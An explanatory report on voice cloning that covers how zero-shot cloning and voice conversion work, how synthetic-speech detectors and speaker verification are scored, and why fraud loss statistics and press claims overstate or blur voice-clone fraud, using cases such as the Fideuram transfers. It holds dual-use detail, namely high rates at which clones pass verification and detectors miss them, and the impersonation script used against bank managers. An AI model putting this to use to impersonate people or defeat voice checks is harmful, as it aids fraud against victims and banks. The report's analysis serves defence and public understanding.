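# Voice Cloning, Fraud and the Limits of Synthetic Speech Detection

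## How voices are cloned and how detectors are scored

Voice cloning uses software to produce speech in a real person's voice. The resulting voice clone can contain words the person never spoke. The technique has ordinary uses in dubbing, games and voice assistants, and it can give people who have lost their speech a voice close to their original one. Criminals use it to pose as a relative in trouble, a director requesting a payment, or an account holder phoning a bank.

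*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces synthetic speech back more than five decades. For most of that time, imitating a particular person took many recordings of them and a lot of specialist labour. Today a few seconds of audio are enough, and some systems run on a phone. To judge any defence against clones, readers need to know roughly how cloning works and what a figure such as "5% error" measures.

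### From a short sample to a cloned voice

Most voice cloning uses text-to-speech software that takes two inputs, the text to be spoken and a short recording of the person to imitate. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built such a system at Google from three neural networks, and most newer systems still divide the work in the same way.

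The first network, a speaker encoder, reduces the sample to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (256 in the Google system). Recordings of the same person should produce similar embeddings, and recordings of different people should produce very different ones. The second network takes the embedding and new text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. The third, a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

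The Google team trained the encoder on voice-search recordings from 18,000 people. The training task, borrowed from security, was to place clips of the same speaker together and clips of different speakers apart. The team did not specify which features of a voice the network should use. After training, the encoder could place a new voice from about five seconds of speech without being retrained on that speaker, which is why the method is called zero-shot cloning. The early clones were recognisable but not very convincing. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave clones of speakers new to the system 3.28 in one set of recordings, compared with 4.67 for two real clips of the same person and 2.25 for clips of two different people of the same sex.

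Many newer systems replace the spectrogram with audio tokens. A program called a codec cuts sound into short frames and represents each frame with a few entries from a fixed codebook, which turns speech into a string of symbols. A model can then continue the string as a chatbot continues a sentence. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which cloned a voice from a three-second sample. It also preserved the sample's emotion and room acoustics.

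ZONOS3-Mini, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, is a current example of the whole chain. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that reduces the voice sample to 192 numbers, a main model that predicts 15 frames of ten tokens each for every second of speech, and a decoder that serves as the vocoder, turning tokens into sound. The model is fast largely because it predicts only 150 tokens for each second of audio, which contains 44,100 individual sound samples.

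Some systems can also take the sample directly as tokens, without first reducing it to an embedding. This keeps more of the prosody (the rhythm and melody of the speech), but it can also reproduce flaws in the recording.

### Speaking live in another voice

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software renders the same words in another person's voice, with the original timing and much of the original intonation. A fraudster using live conversion can interrupt, hesitate or answer an unexpected question just by talking, whereas with text-to-speech someone or something has to write each reply before the clone can speak it.

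The hard part of converting one voice into another is separating the words from the voice. If the software keeps too much of the caller's own voice, the output sounds like a blend of two people, but if it removes too much, the intonation is lost as well. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained their network on speech from which another program had already removed the speaker's identity. The network learned to take words and rhythm from the incoming speech, and timbre only from a short reference clip.

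They checked the result with cosine similarity, the usual way to compare embeddings. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Converted speech scored 0.52 against the target speaker and 0.17 against the original speaker.

Delay used to limit live conversion, because the software had to receive a little of the upcoming speech before it could produce any sound. Li and colleagues put that built-in wait, excluding computing time, at 40 to 60 milliseconds for three earlier systems and 20 for their own. With computing time included, the delay is 77 milliseconds for *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) and about 212 for *MeanVC* (2025), which needed only one core of a server processor. The telephone network adds its own delay, but a fifth of a second is unlikely to give a caller away.

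### What fell between 2016 and 2026

In *WaveNet* (2016), van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's English text-to-speech voice on 24.6 hours of recordings from one professional speaker. That autumn Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a research project that needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). The Google encoder of 2018 needed about five seconds, and VALL-E needed three in 2023.

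The comparison between 24.6 hours and three seconds is a little unfair, because DeepMind used the recordings it had in pursuit of quality, and its paper does not present 24.6 hours as a minimum. Still, newer systems need far less of the target's voice because they learn mostly from other people's speech. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech. Three years later, *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) described an Alibaba system trained on more than 5 million hours, and ZONOS3-Mini was trained on 6.1 million. After training on so many voices, a model needs only a short sample of a new voice to determine how it compares with them.

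"Three seconds" is best read as the minimum a system will accept, and more audio still helps up to a point. In tests on four speakers, *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish cloning system, found that similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of reference speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, the system garbled its words. Background noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech also made it skip between 29% and 49% of the words.

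Delay fell sharply as well. The original WaveNet produced sound one sample at a time, each depending on those before it. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that this design generated 172 samples a second on a graphics card. One second of their speech contained 24,000 samples, so it took about 140 seconds to compute. Their replacement produced more than 500,000 samples a second, over 20 times faster than real time, and Google put it into its Assistant. By January 2026, the smaller Qwen3-TTS model could deliver its first packet of audio in 97 milliseconds. By November, ZONOS3-Mini could generate speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, starting within 800 milliseconds, and on a MacBook Air laptop, starting within 450.

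The cost of cloning a voice is harder to track because vendors' prices vary so much. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three commercial services that charge roughly $0.73, $15 and $645 to build one voice, as well as free models that take between ten minutes and two hours to train. All of these figures are for systems that retrain on the target speaker. Zero-shot cloning skips that step, and both Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Someone who already owns a suitable laptop can now clone another voice for almost nothing.

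### Deceiving a person and deceiving a machine

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to deceive either a person or a machine. The person, such as a grandparent or a clerk in a finance department, hears a familiar voice telling an urgent story, often over a poor line. The machine is typically a bank's telephone system that checks the caller's voice automatically. The story doesn't affect this check, which the clone passes if its score is high enough.

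A clone that fools listeners does not necessarily fool a detector, or vice versa. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of clone on both. Three listeners heard a real clip from a recorded meeting and a clone of the same sentence, then chose the one they thought was real. The researchers also ran clones and real recordings through AASIST, a detector its developers had trained on synthetic speech from 2019.

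| Synthesiser | Listeners chose the clone as real | Detector flagged the clone | Detector flagged the real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, from an embedding | 35.6% | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-TTS, from sample and transcript | 27% | 13% | 17% |
| Chatterbox | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6% | 89% | 17% |
| F5-TTS | 1% | 36% | 14% |

Qwen3-TTS was the best at fooling both the listeners and the detector, but the two rankings differ below first place. F5-TTS almost never fooled the listeners, yet the detector missed 64% of its clips. XTTS-v2 fooled listeners somewhat more often, but the detector caught nearly all of its clips. Baroudi and colleagues conclude that whether a detector recognises a clone depends on the synthesiser and has little to do with how good the clone sounds.

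The percentages in the listeners' column probably overstate how well people can detect a cloned voice over the telephone. The panel was small, and its three members had the real recording beside the clone, knew that one of the two was fake and could replay both. Someone answering a call has none of these advantages. The researchers used an old detector exactly as its developers had published it, so its scores don't show how well the best detectors can perform.

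### "Is this Anna?" and "Is this synthetic?"

Software that checks voices can do two jobs, which people often confuse. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* and treat systems that do both as a third category.

Speaker verification is the check used in "my voice is my password" systems. Anna, a bank customer, records a few phrases when she enrols, and the bank stores an embedding of her voice. When someone later calls and claims to be Anna, the system computes a new embedding and passes the caller if it is close enough to the stored one.

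Developers train a detector on many examples of real and synthetic speech to find traces of the synthesiser, whoever the voice belongs to. Unlike speaker verification, it does not compare the voice with recordings of a particular person. It should therefore flag a navigation app's synthetic voice, even if that voice imitates no one, and pass a skilled human impressionist, whom verification should reject.

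A detector should label a good clone of Anna's voice "synthetic", but a verification system will probably accept it, because verification measures only resemblance to Anna, which the cloning system was built to produce. The two technologies are closely linked, and the encoder in Google's 2018 system was itself a speaker verification network. A bank that relies on verification alone is therefore judging callers by much the same measure of resemblance that the forger used to make the clone.

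Clark and colleagues used a verification model to score how well clones matched their speakers, on a scale up to 100. On clean speech from 35 languages, ZONOS3-Mini's clones averaged 83.4, while real recordings of the same speakers averaged only 70.7. The clones probably scored higher because they are generated to match the speaker's embedding directly, while real recordings vary with mood, health and microphone.

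The advantage disappeared on rougher recordings from everyday settings, where clones scored 77.3 and real speech 79.3. In the last stage of training, the developers had rewarded the model partly for its score from the same verification software. But that explains little of the result on clean speech, because the clones already scored 83.1 before that stage.

Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether a speaker verification system accepts clones. They set the system to wrongly accept a different human speaker only once in 10,000 attempts. At that setting, it accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from three free synthesisers. Each synthesiser learned from 20 minutes of speech from each of the 50 Mandarin speakers, so the result does not carry over directly to clones made from a three-second sample. It does show that how well a system rejects human impostors is a poor guide to how well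 it rejects clones.

### Threshold, miss and false alarm

A detector does not usually produce a plain yes or no. It produces a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as synthetic. Suppose that a detector scores clips from 0 to 100, with higher meaning more suspicious, and that a tester gives it ten real clips and ten synthetic ones:

- Real clips: 3, 8, 12, 17, 21, 24, 35, 41, 58, 72
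- Synthetic clips: 30, 45, 55, 63, 69, 77, 84, 88, 93, 97

The detector flags a clip as synthetic if its score reaches the threshold. A miss is a synthetic clip that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a real clip that reaches it. Because the scores of real and synthetic clips overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

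| Threshold | False alarms among 10 real clips | Misses among 10 synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 |

At a threshold of 50, the detector flags two in ten real clips as synthetic and accepts two in ten synthetic clips as real. Both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A lower EER is better, and 0% would mean that some threshold separates real and synthetic clips perfectly.

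The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen synthetic clip as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. For example, ten clips of each kind make 100 possible pairs, and if the synthetic clip scores higher in 90 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

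The EER is useful for ranking detectors, and Sun and colleagues credit the early public benchmarks with making it the standard measure. But it measures errors at a threshold that a bank might never choose. A bank unwilling to accuse honest customers would set this detector's threshold at 75, and half of the clones would get through. Readers cannot infer that from the 20% EER alone.

A second problem is that testers find the threshold that makes the two error rates equal only after they know which clips are synthetic. Anyone running a detector has to set the threshold in advance and keep it as callers, telephones and synthesisers change. Baroudi and colleagues tested their detector this way, using the threshold it came with. It missed 87% of Qwen3-TTS clones made from a sample and transcript, and raised false alarms on 17% of the matching real recordings. Since it flagged real speech at least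 as often as cloned speech, an alert was no evidence of a clone.

Error rates from small tests are also imprecise. With only ten clips of each kind, one misclassified clip changes an error rate by ten percentage points. Two errors in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Speaker verification has the same trade-off, here between false acceptances, which let the wrong person in, and false rejections, which turn the right person away. The EER is again the point where the two rates are equal. A false acceptance rate depends on which impostors were tested. The one-in-10,000 rate in the study by Hong and colleagues covers only human speakers, so a vendor can truthfully quote a figure like that without having tested any clones.

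Some benchmarks therefore score both defences together. ASVspoof, a series of public detector contests that began in 2015, later used the tandem detection cost function, which rates a detector jointly with the verification system it protects.

The last term is the base rate, the share of all calls or clips that are synthetic. In the example it is 50%, because the tester chose ten synthetic clips and ten real ones. The base rate doesn't affect the EER or the AUC, but it does affect how likely an alert is to be right. Where clones are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong alerts than right ones. A benchmark's base rate can be very different from that of real traffic. About 234,000 of the 260,000 clips in the first ASVspoof collection were synthetic, a base rate of 90%, which is far higher than on any bank's telephone line.

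## What complaint figures and surveys say about losses

Nobody labels which real phone calls used synthetic speech, so public statistics on voice-clone fraud come from people who complained to an authority or answered a survey. These statistics depend on what victims noticed, and a good clone is hard to notice.

In the United States, victims of online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* was the first to count complaints related to AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893,346,472, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints that year. Only a small part of the AI-related losses has any stated link to cloned voices.

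### How a complaint becomes "AI related"

IC3 files each complaint under a single crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion. A complaint can also carry a descriptor, a tag for the tool or medium of the crime. The three descriptors are "AI Related", cryptocurrency and crimes against children. The FBI applies "AI Related" when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition does not require a recording, voice analysis or any other evidence that the criminal used AI. As worded, it would cover a fake investment scheme that promised victims an AI trading program.

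Some press coverage has overstated how certain the label is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI wrote only of a "reported AI-nexus".

Voice cloning has no descriptor of its own. The nearest thing to a breakdown is the division of AI-related complaints by crime type:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
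|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| All other listed types | 6,854 | $78.2m | – |
| Not in any listed type | 8,868 | $94.8m | – |

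The last row is the difference between the FBI's totals and the sum of its line items. The breakdown omits two-fifths of the AI-related complaints, and the notes on the data give no reason.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, with an average loss of about $145,000 per complaint. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these schemes mainly to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and some also use generated videos and voices of celebrities or executives. Some of those voices are presumably clones, but the report does not separate schemes that use them from those that use text. Cryptocurrency was involved in 74% of the AI-related losses according to one table in the report and 83% according to another.

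Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals pose as a director or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The FBI names voice cloning as one possible tool for this fraud, along with chatbots that write official-sounding emails. The 135 complaints averaged about $224,000 each, so a few calls with a cloned voice could account for much of the total, but it is also possible that none of the losses involved voice cloning.

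The figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because 2025 is the first year with a count. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, close to the 37% they reported of losses to all online crime. The figures therefore give little evidence that AI-related fraud falls especially on older people.

### Distress scams

Most people associate voice cloning with the distress scam, in which someone poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money. The FBI classifies it under confidence and romance fraud and puts 2025 losses at just over $5 million, equal to about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

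Even this figure is ambiguous. It appears in the report's chapter on AI, directly after an explanation that criminals clone the voices of loved ones, but the sentence reporting it does not limit the losses to calls that involved AI. The $5 million may cover all distress scams, in which case the share due to cloned voices is unknown, or only complaints that mention AI, in which case it leaves out victims who never suspected a clone.

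Distress scams are older than voice cloning. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, reported on a survey of 51,200 adults by the Justice Department's statistics bureau. Based on the survey, about 45,000 adults had lost money in the previous year to someone posing as a family member. The estimate is rough, because in a sample of this size it rests on only about ten people. But the interviews took place in late 2017, before Google had published its five-second cloning system, so nearly all of those callers must have used an ordinary human voice.

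Reported losses to distress scams have not obviously risen since 2020–21. Fox News' *Scams targeting older Americans, many using AI, caused over $1 billion* cites an FBI figure of $13 million lost to "grandparent and person-in-need scams" between January 2020 and June 2021. That is nearly $9 million a year, more than the figure for 2025. The two categories may not match, and grandparents deceived by telephone may not think to complain to an internet crime centre. Still, the claim that cloning has caused a surge in distress-scam losses needs evidence other than these complaints.

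### Impostors with no particular voice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, publishes a much larger figure. Americans filed more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, and reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) sorts these reports by whom the criminal claimed to be: a romantic interest, an official, a relative in distress, a well-known business or technical support staff. AI is not one of its 29 main categories. The reports are unverified, and only 22% of those about impostors in 2024 included a loss.

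The FTC reported that more than half of the money lost in 2025 went to criminals posing as businesses (nearly $1 billion) or government agencies (about $920 million). A caller claiming to be from a bank's fraud department is normally a stranger, so the victim has no familiar voice to compare with the caller's. Criminals may well use synthetic speech in such calls to hide an accent or make more calls at once, but they rarely need to copy a particular person's voice.

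Many imposter scams involve no voice. Reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of fake text messages about unpaid road tolls. Voice cloning may account for some of the $3.5 billion, but the FTC's categories don't show how much.

The FBI and FTC totals should not be added together either. Some of the same losses appear in both, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's IC3, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

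### "One in four" and "$2.3 billion"

Surveys can reach victims who never complained, but their results depend heavily on the question. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed 7,000 people in several countries. According to Dallas Express' *AI Voice Cloning Scams Surge* (2026), one in four had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. This result is often repeated as a claim that one person in four has been the target of such a scam.

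The last five words make a large difference. Suppose one adult in 100 has received such a call, the calls are spread at random, and each person would hear about any call received by 25 friends and relatives. Then 23% of respondents would truthfully answer yes. The survey result is therefore compatible with far fewer than 25% of adults having received a call themselves. Receiving a call is also different from losing money, and respondents could not check that the voice was a clone. McAfee has a commercial interest in a high number, but the wording alone is enough to explain one.

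The same article gives a second popular figure, saying that voice-cloning scams "contributed to" older Americans losing more than $2.3 billion. It cites "one analysis" without an author, year or method, and a search for the analysis found nothing. The claim is also hard to reconcile with official data. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses of every kind to the FBI in 2025, less than a sixth of that sum. They reported losing $2.4 billion to all fraud in 2024, according to the FTC. Someone may have attributed a similar total for all fraud to voice cloning, but this can't be confirmed without the original analysis.

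Fox 4's *AI voice scams surge 241% post-pandemic, Americans lost more than $12 billion*, a local television report, mistakenly put 2023 losses to AI voice scams at more than $12.5 billion. The figure appears to come from the FBI's $12.5 billion total for all internet crime that year, which included ransomware and undelivered goods.

### Victims who miss a clone and victims who assume one

Suppose a woman wires money after hearing a clone of her grandson's voice. If she never suspects software, she will report that someone impersonated him, and her complaint will get no AI tag. Her mistake would be easy to make, since the best clones in the test by Baroudi and colleagues fooled listeners about a third of the time.

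Victims can just as easily mistake a human impostor for a cloned voice. The 2017 survey suggests that a human caller who cries, keeps the conversation short and blames a bad line can pass for a grandson. Today the victim of such a call has probably read official warnings about cloned voices, so a clone seems the obvious explanation afterwards, and perhaps a less embarrassing one. There is usually no recording of the call to check.

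The FBI stresses the first of these errors. It compares the total cost of investment fraud, more than $8 billion, with the $632 million that had a reported link to AI, and says the gap shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap cannot show it, because the figures would be the same if the criminals in all the other cases had used no AI.

Nobody has measured how often complaints are wrongly labeled as involving AI, or how often AI-assisted fraud goes unlabeled. Because only 2.2% of complaints carry the label, even small error rates could greatly distort the count. If victims wrongly blamed AI in just 1% of the million complaints, about 10,000 labels would be false, nearly half of the total. And if every label were correct but only one victim of AI-assisted fraud in ten mentioned AI, about 200,000 cases would still be unlabeled. The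 $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses to AI, let alone for losses to voice clones.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Most fraud victims never tell the authorities, and several organisations have tried to correct for this. The best-known recent attempt, the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), divides the losses reported to the FBI by the share of victims who report. It takes that share to be 14%, the proportion of fraud victims in the 2017 survey who had told the police, which amounts to multiplying reported losses by about 7.1. In a July update, the federation applied this multiplier to the FBI's figures for 2025, raising total losses from $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion and AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

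The method assumes that lost money goes unreported at the same rate as incidents. The Federation concedes that people with large losses may be more likely to report them. It argues that no established national estimate reliably measures the difference, so it keeps the assumption.

The survey that supplied the 14% includes such a measure. Morgan found that victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. The 14% who reported accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion lost, or 45% of the money. Dividing reported losses by 45% gives a much smaller correction than dividing by 14%.

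| Share of losses assumed reported | All online crime, 2025 | AI-related losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $209bn | $8.9bn |
| 14% (the Federation's choice) | $148bn | $6.3bn |
| 20% | $104bn | $4.5bn |
| 45% (share of money reported to police in 2017) | $47bn | $2.0bn |

The lowest estimate may not be the best. Telling the police is not the same as filing a complaint with IC3, and only 10% of victims in the survey had contacted any federal consumer agency, including IC3. The survey also left out businesses and found hardly any victims of investment fraud, which now accounts for 41% of losses reported to the FBI. It is a poor basis for any multiplier applied to 2025, but it does undermine the Federation's claim that losses in 2024 were at least $119 billion.

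The correction may be even smaller for distress scams. Morgan groups fake relatives with romance fraud, and the 37% of victims in that group who told the police accounted for 71% of the money lost. Dividing the FBI's $5 million by that 71% gives about $7 million, while the Federation's multiplier would give about $36 million. The group included only a few dozen people, so neither result deserves much confidence.

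As a check on its total, the Federation cites a 2024 consumer survey by IPX1031, a property-exchange company, in which 30% of adults said they had been victims in the past year, with average losses of $1,600. Across the adult population, that comes to $128 billion. But the 2017 government survey, the source of the Federation's reporting rate, found that 1.25% of adults had been victims in a year, with total losses of $3.2 billion, including unreported losses. Fraud has grown since 2017, but much of a fortyfold difference must come from how each survey defined a victim and asked the question. The government survey counted only people who had lost money and not got it back.

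The FTC's estimates are just as uncertain. Its testimony cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses. For older adults, its estimates range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

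Multiplying reported losses to account for unreported fraud does not correct errors in the AI label. The $6.3 billion estimate is still affected by complaints in which victims wrongly blamed AI or failed to mention it, and it also assumes that AI-related fraud goes unreported at the same rate as other fraud. The $148 billion total already includes these losses, because the FBI attaches the AI label to complaints that already have a crime type. However, the Consumer Federation of America's press release accompanying the update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), described them as an extra loss, stating that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

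Better official figures may take time. The GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the government agree on a definition of scams and produce a single estimate of their cost. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

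## What individual fraud cases show

Complaint totals show how much money was lost, but not what the criminals said or why people believed them. Those details come mainly from individual cases, mostly as reported by journalists. Reports of the best-known cases tend to state as fact that criminals cloned a voice, often with little evidence.

A victim can usually establish that a call was fake by ringing the person who seemed to be speaking. This does not show that the voice was cloned, because a good mimic or an accomplice with a similar voice could have sounded the same to the victim. Proving that criminals used a clone requires other evidence, such as a recording that specialists can examine, cloning software on a suspect's computer, or a confession. Even a recording may be inconclusive, because detectors miss many clones and flag some real voices as fake.

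### Eleven transfers in three days

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 it sent about €95 million to criminals. The public learned of this only in September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported it. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Court of Milan's seizure decree. It is a second-hand summary that reads like a translation from Italian, but its figures add up, unlike those in some other accounts.

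On 23 February Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but according to Williams, the familiar tone and the sender's references convinced him. The impostor wrote that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and that the money had to pass through Fideuram to prevent a leak from ruining the deal. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) says instead that the pretext was technical problems preventing Intesa from acting directly. It adds that a sum near €100 million was normal for an operation of this kind.

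Then a man contacted Molesini claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian office of the international law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew the real Nastasi personally. According to press accounts, the impostor telephoned, and Molesini thought he recognised the voice. The impostor asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

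The criminals had also prepared the man who would make the payments, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive had told him on WhatsApp to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini made that request, each manager seemed to confirm the story to the other, although both had heard it from the same criminals.

| Date | Transfers | Amount | Recipient |
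|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98m | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI |
| 24 February | 6 | €47.64m | Other Portuguese companies |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.57m | A company called Goldspring, at the Bank of China in Hong Kong |
| Total | 11 | €95.18m | |

The amount for 24 February is the decree's total minus the amounts for the other two days. By that calculation, more than half of the money went to Portuguese companies, although most press reports say it went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

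On 25 February the Portuguese bank Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's internal checks then uncovered the fraud. The press reports leave out this warning. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026), which retells Corriere's story, credits Fideuram's own controls with raising the alarm, as do the two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). If Williams has the order right, the first effective challenge came from a bank that had not heard the story about a secret takeover.

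Fideuram recovered all of the money sent to Hong Kong. The authorities blocked another €13.1 million that was still at Banco BPI. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, a figure that also appears in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. On these figures, all the missing money left Fideuram in the first two days and went through Portugal.

Reuters' sources put the missing sum at about €36 million, but they also said that Fideuram had lost €95 million and recovered roughly €53 million, which would leave €42 million. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) says €59 million was recovered, which would leave €36 million, but the recoveries it lists total only a little over €53 million. A judge signed the seizure order in May, so later recoveries could explain the €36 million figure, although none of these reports mentions any. For now, €39.5 million is the better-supported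 figure.

Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation.

### Was the lawyer's voice synthetic?

The claim that the criminals cloned Nastasi's voice has two known origins. Il Post and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) both attribute it to Corriere's reconstruction, while Reuters attributes it to two unnamed sources, who may or may not be independent of Corriere's. Neither Reuters nor the Italian reports that repeat Corriere's account cite a recording, a laboratory test or software found on a suspect's computer. Il Giornale's first article says the use of AI came to light afterwards, but not who discovered it or how.

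The court appears to have been more cautious in its decree. Williams's account of the decree describes the false Nastasi only as an impostor who used the lawyer's name, and mentions no software in his approach to Molesini. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that the court found the voice to be synthetic.

The decree identifies one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. Investigators found the name by tracing stolen funds that the criminals had converted into cryptocurrency, not by tracing the voice. At least $4,260 ended up in an online casino account in that name. Investigators have not yet established whether he controlled the account, and Sky TG24 reports that the name may be a false identity. Even a successful prosecution might not establish how the criminals produced the voice.

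A clone is still a reasonable guess. Il Post points out that criminals can often find recordings of prominent people in interviews, conference talks and company videos. By February 2026, free software could clone a voice from a few seconds of such recordings. Molesini also knew the real lawyer, so an impostor who didn't imitate the lawyer's voice would have taken a considerable risk. But this shows only that a clone was possible and useful, and a talented mimic could have worked from the same recordings.

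The voice was also a small part of the deception. Reuters calls the fraud an "AI messaging scam" in its headline and says in its opening sentence that the criminals used AI to impersonate senior executives, but the only specific use of AI it describes at Fideuram is the copying of the lawyer's voice. Messina and Fideuram's chief executive, the two people with the most authority in the story, were impersonated only in text messages, which anyone can write. The call added apparent confirmation from an outside lawyer whom Molesini trusted, and the forged papers gave the bank documents to put on file.

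Secrecy may have mattered most, because a chairman who believes that a leak would wreck a takeover has a reason not to ask the colleagues who could expose the fraud. Molesini could have called Messina on the number he already had or called the law firm's switchboard, and the head of finance could have called his own chief executive. Any of these calls would probably have stopped the transfers, whether the lawyer's voice was synthetic or human. A perfect detector on Molesini's phone would have caught at most the false lawyer, and only if the voice was a clone.

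### How the AI label spreads

A day after the Fideuram story broke, il Giornale's second article reported that two more frauds against banks were under investigation in Milan, one of about €24 million and one of about €2 million, and described voice cloning as central to both. Three days later, Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) gave a more careful account. It reported that in the larger case a manager had authorised the payments after receiving emails that seemed to come from an employee of her own bank. It added that voice cloning had come up in the Milan investigations as a whole, but that not every source said a cloned voice was used in each fraud.

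The two articles could both be correct, because the criminals could have sent emails and also telephoned. But the emails are the only part of the larger fraud that Businessonline.it could describe with any confidence. Someone counting "voice-clone frauds" from headlines would find three at Italian banks in 2026, but the published details include a call in a familiar voice in only one of them.

Criminals ran the same kind of fraud before voice cloning was cheap. Williams found a man with the same name as the Fideuram suspect in US Justice Department records. Israel had extradited the man, and an American court sentenced him to 43 months in prison in 2018. He had pleaded guilty to taking part in a ring whose members posed as company executives and persuaded employees to wire money for confidential transactions, including "secret" takeovers. The ring took in more than $1 million. As Williams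 concedes, the earlier case proves nothing about the suspect's guilt, and a shared name is weak evidence that the two are the same person.

The American case is more useful as evidence about the method, because it shows that criminals had nearly the whole Fideuram script before they had voice cloning. The ring must have been active before the 2018 sentence, when cloning a voice from a short sample was at best brand new. Williams's summary of the case includes an impersonated executive, a secret deal and rapid transfers between accounts, but no synthetic voice.

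### A minister, a video meeting and a German accent

Massimo Moratti, a businessman and former president of the football club Inter, lost nearly €1 million in 2025 to someone posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister. The impostor asked for the money to free two hostages in the Middle East, but the hostages did not exist. Prosecutors later returned almost all of the money. Reuters states as fact that the criminals used AI to mimic Crosetto's voice. The first il Giornale article refers only to a "fake" Crosetto, and it presents the cloned voice at Fideuram as a major advance on earlier frauds, including the one against Moratti. Neither report cites a recording or an expert analysis.

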